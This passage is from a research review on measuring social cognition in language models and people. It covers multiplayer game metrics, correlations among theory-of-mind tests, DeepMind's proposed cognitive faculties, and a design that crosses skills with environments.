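In every round, the players exchange private messages in pairs, then privately predict what the others will do, then act. These rounds yield seven measures for each player. *Theory of mind* is how accurately the player predicts the others' actions, and *transparency* is how accurately they predict its actions. *Influence* is how much its messages change what the others think and do, and *amenability* is how much their messages change what it thinks and does. *Assertiveness* is how much its actions harm the others. *Planning* and *learning* are ratings of its private reasoning.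 An LLM judge scores influence, amenability, planning and learning.

Shoresh and colleagues then tested how well different kinds of information predicted which of two players would do better. They measured this using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| One overall rating per model | 0.67 |
| One rating per model, adjusted for each kind of game | 0.69 |
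| One to seven unnamed skills per model, weighted differently in each kind of game | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The seven measures, with the same weights in every game | 0.75 |
| The seven measures, with separate weights for each kind of game | 0.82 |

When the weights were the same in every game, influence and transparency mattered most, followed by learning (also called adaptability) and assertiveness. Theory of mind and planning mattered least. The researchers suggest that talking, influencing events and adapting may be better than overthinking.

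This doesn't show that theory of mind is unimportant, partly because of how the measures are defined. Suppose GPT-5 plays a two-player game against Kimi K2 and predicts 80% of its moves, while Kimi K2 predicts 60% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 is then 20 points ahead on theory of mind and 20 points behind on transparency, because both gaps come from subtracting the same two numbers, in opposite orders. So if the more transparent player tends to win two-player games, the better predictor must tend to lose them. Influence and amenability are related in the same way. Adding players weakens the link but doesn't remove it.

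The influence rating may also partly measure winning itself. The judge based it on what the other players decided after the conversation, and a player who has persuaded everyone to accept a small share has nearly won already. The researchers tested their predictions on models left out of the fitting, but the measures still came from the same game as the result. Using the first half of a game to predict the second half would be a fairer test.

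The judge's ratings were also noisy. On a scale from 0 to 3, a second judge gave the same score in 54% of 25,847 cases. The two were within one point in 81% of cases, but two judges choosing scores at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

The most direct test of whether social skills are separate fitted several unnamed skills per model. If models had different strengths and each game drew on a different mix of them, this should have predicted the results better than a single rating, but it barely did. With only eight models, this result is only suggestive. The seven measures did predict the results better, perhaps because they describe how a model played in that particular game. A model's profile on these measures correlated at only 0.27 between different kinds of game, although the profiles of different models playing the same kind of game were essentially uncorrelated.

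### Whether people's scores agree

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for much longer. In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave a range of theory-of-mind tasks to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults, and found hardly any correlation between the tasks at any age. Among the adults, correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125.

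Other studies are more encouraging. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, reviewed 273 studies that used 75 tests. Of the 93 correlations they could compare, 63 were above 0.19, their threshold for a meaningful link. When a study reported several correlations for the same pair of tests, they counted the highest, which makes the result look more favourable.

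Weak correlations don't necessarily mean that the tests measure different skills, because noisy tests can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The usual correction is

r_corrected = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂),

where a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. In the study by Montgomery and colleagues, Strange Stories had a reliability of 0.48, and a test of beliefs about beliefs had 0.69. Their correlation of 0.27 becomes 0.47 after correction. For Strange Stories and the test of reading mental states from photographs of eyes, the correlation rises from 0.08 to 0.21. So noise hides a good deal of agreement, but even the corrected figures are far from 1.

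Many tests are also too easy for adults. Yeung and colleagues found that average scores were near the maximum on about half of the tests with usable data. This causes the same problem as SocialAI's scores near zero.

The tests don't separate theory of mind from other abilities very well either. In Montgomery's sample, Strange Stories correlated at 0.22 with vocabulary, slightly more than with a test that asks people to describe animated shapes that seem to have intentions (0.18). *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* gave 89 people the eyes test, stories about mental states, and stories about physical events, which are close to an asocial control. The eyes test correlated at 0.42 with the mental-state stories and 0.35 with the physical ones. Age may have raised both correlations because the sample mixed children with adults, but the difference between them is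 too small to show that the eyes test measures anything specifically social.

Researchers don't agree on how many skills make up theory of mind. Yeung and colleagues cite studies that found a single underlying ability in children and adolescents. In Montgomery's data, three of the five tests formed a group, and all three involve explaining what characters in a story do. Asgarizadeh, Shoumali and Tahan (2025), in *The common structure of mentalizing*, pooled the items from eight existing measures and found ten factors. The number seems to depend partly on which tests the researchers include. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, write that psychologists still debate whether theory of mind is a single entity.

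Yeung and colleagues give two conditions for showing that theory of mind has parts. First, tests of the same part should group together, apart from tests of the other parts, or there is no evidence that the parts are separate. Second, the groups should still correlate with each other, since without that correlation there is no reason to call them parts of the same thing.

The results from people don't carry over directly to AI, because correlations depend on how much the test-takers differ. Most adults can follow a story and remember who was in the room. A set of models may include some that can't, and these will do badly on every test, which raises the correlation between any two tests. This may be one reason scores correlate weakly in people but strongly in SocialGym's ten models.

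Zhang and colleagues tested a narrower range of models, all of them leading ones. They gave each model the Director Task and also showed it still frames from silent clips in which one triangle seems to coax, mock or trick another. LLM judges rated how well the model's description captured the intentions. The models' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of −0.19. With only nine models, the 95% range is roughly −0.76 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive.

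Another problem is that the scoring of the Director Task can penalize models for correctly identifying what the director could see. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by the gap between their score on this and their score on choosing the right block, with a smaller gap counting as better. Seven of the nine models never chose the right block, so their gap equaled their score on what the director could see, and a higher score gave them a lower rank.

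### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes ten cognitive faculties for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across all cognitive abilities). It classes eight as basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are "composite faculties", which require a system to combine several of the basic ones.

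They divide social cognition into social perception, theory of mind and social skills. Social perception covers cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice, and social skills include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. They say that problem solving relies heavily on planning, reasoning and learning from context, but don't list the abilities that social cognition relies on.

Burnell and colleagues also want tasks that isolate each faculty, so that a low score can be traced to one weakness. This is difficult for a composite faculty such as social cognition, because removing the other faculties might leave nothing to test. They also plan to compare each system with a representative sample of adults on all ten faculties, which offers another way to locate the weakness. If a system does as well as most people on the eight basic faculties but much worse on social cognition,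 poor memory or reasoning is an unlikely explanation. But if social cognition always rises and falls with the basic faculties, scoring it separately adds little.

DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, found few good tests for some of the faculties, so they invited the public to design new ones. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes across five tracks, one of them for social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April, and results were due on 1 June. The announcement predates the entries. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the winners, covers only that team's entries on metacognition and executive functions, so neither source shows what the social-cognition track produced.

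The winner's account shows that even a basic faculty is hard to isolate. To test executive functions, zxsimon wanted games so simple that nobody would lose for lack of skill at the game itself, with a winning strategy that clearly depended on the ability being tested. In one game, Qwen3-30B found on its third turn which creature was best to fight with, but it kept testing the others until about turn 13. The rules then changed, and it failed to adapt. zxsimon attributes this to poor working memory combined with poor flexibility. A failure in a social game could have these causes and several more.

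### Separate skills or convenient labels

Social skills may really be separate, and the tests too crude to show it. The training experiments by Hua and colleagues and by He and colleagues fit this view, since practice carried over only to closely related tasks. The models learned separate skills, but much narrower ones than "negotiation" or "deception". Better tests might reveal dozens of small skills instead of three or ten large ones.

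The division may instead be mainly a convenient way to diagnose failures. Knowing that an agent never asked anyone, or that it believed the liar, helps people fix it even if neither failure corresponds to a separate faculty. This would explain why adding more skills barely improved Shoresh and colleagues' predictions, and it fits DeepMind's description of social cognition as a composite.

The evidence so far fits the second view better, at least for labels as broad as theory of mind. It isn't decisive, because researchers have rarely tested several social skills in several settings using the same models.

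Even if the labels are only a convenience, we can judge them by whether acting on the diagnosis works. In the Director Task, Zhang and colleagues also asked each model, just before it chose a block, which blocks the director could see. GPT-5.5 went from 0 correct choices out of 12 to 10, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. "Doesn't use what it knows about the other person's view" is therefore a more useful label for GPT-5.5's problem than "lacks theory of mind".

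### Crossing skills with environments

Testing every skill in every environment would be a better way to decide between the two views. Desai and colleagues explain that Campbell and Fiske's method originally required this, but that existing AI benchmarks don't allow it because nobody varied their concepts and formats systematically.

A research group could start by testing four skills, such as tracking what others know, spotting a liar, deciding when to ask, and learning a partner's routine, each in a written conversation, a grid world, a word game and an office calendar. For tracking what others know, a model would have to work out who heard about Linda's dog, which coins a thief can see, what an opponent has learned from earlier hints, and which colleagues missed the message that a meeting had moved.

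This gives 16 scores per model and 120 correlations between pairs of scores. Suppose each score is the sum of four independent parts:

score = general ability + skill + environment + noise.

Let g, k and e be the shares of the variation between models that come from general ability, the particular skill and the particular environment. The table shows the expected correlations in two invented cases, where noise makes up 20% of the variation in each.

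| Pair of scores | Number of pairs | Expected correlation | Separate skills (g = 0.40, k = 0.30, e = 0.10) | Convenient labels (g = 0.40, k = 0.05, e = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different environments | 24 | g + k | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Different skills, same environment | 24 | g + e | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different skills, different environments | 72 | g | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If skills are separate, two tests of lie detection should agree even when one is a conversation and the other a grid world. If the skill labels don't correspond to separate skills, two grid-world tests should agree whatever skills they are supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues found the second pattern in a smaller comparison of bias tests. Scores for gender and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks.

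Some social skills may be easier to isolate than others. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's method to language models that play users with particular personalities. Across three datasets, measures of the same trait by different methods had average correlations of 0.61 to 0.73. On two of the datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility met all the method's requirements in every test. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which sound similar, met the requirements for being distinct in only about 30% to 65% of tests. Similarly, tracking knowledge might be a distinct skill while deciding when to ask is not.

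Each of the 16 tests should also have an asocial control with the same demands on memory and language. In the office, for example, the model could work out which copies of a timetable are out of date instead of which colleagues are mistaken. It's tempting to subtract the control score and treat the rest as social skill, but differences between scores are very noisy. If both versions have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the difference is only

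(0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33.

The researchers would need many more episodes per test, or a statistical model that estimates the shared part directly.

They would also need many models. Desai and colleagues tested 53, but these came from only 31 families, and models in the same family tend to have similar strengths. The researchers could reduce the influence of general ability by choosing models with similar overall performance. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main dimension all the scores share, but if social skill improves along with other abilities, this could remove some of it too.

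Training would test the same question with far fewer models. The group could train two copies of one model in the conversation, the grid world and the word game, one to track what others know and the other to spot liars. It could then test both copies in the office on working out which colleagues had missed the message about the meeting and on spotting liars. If each copy did clearly better than the other at the skill it had practised, both would have learned skills they could use in a new setting.
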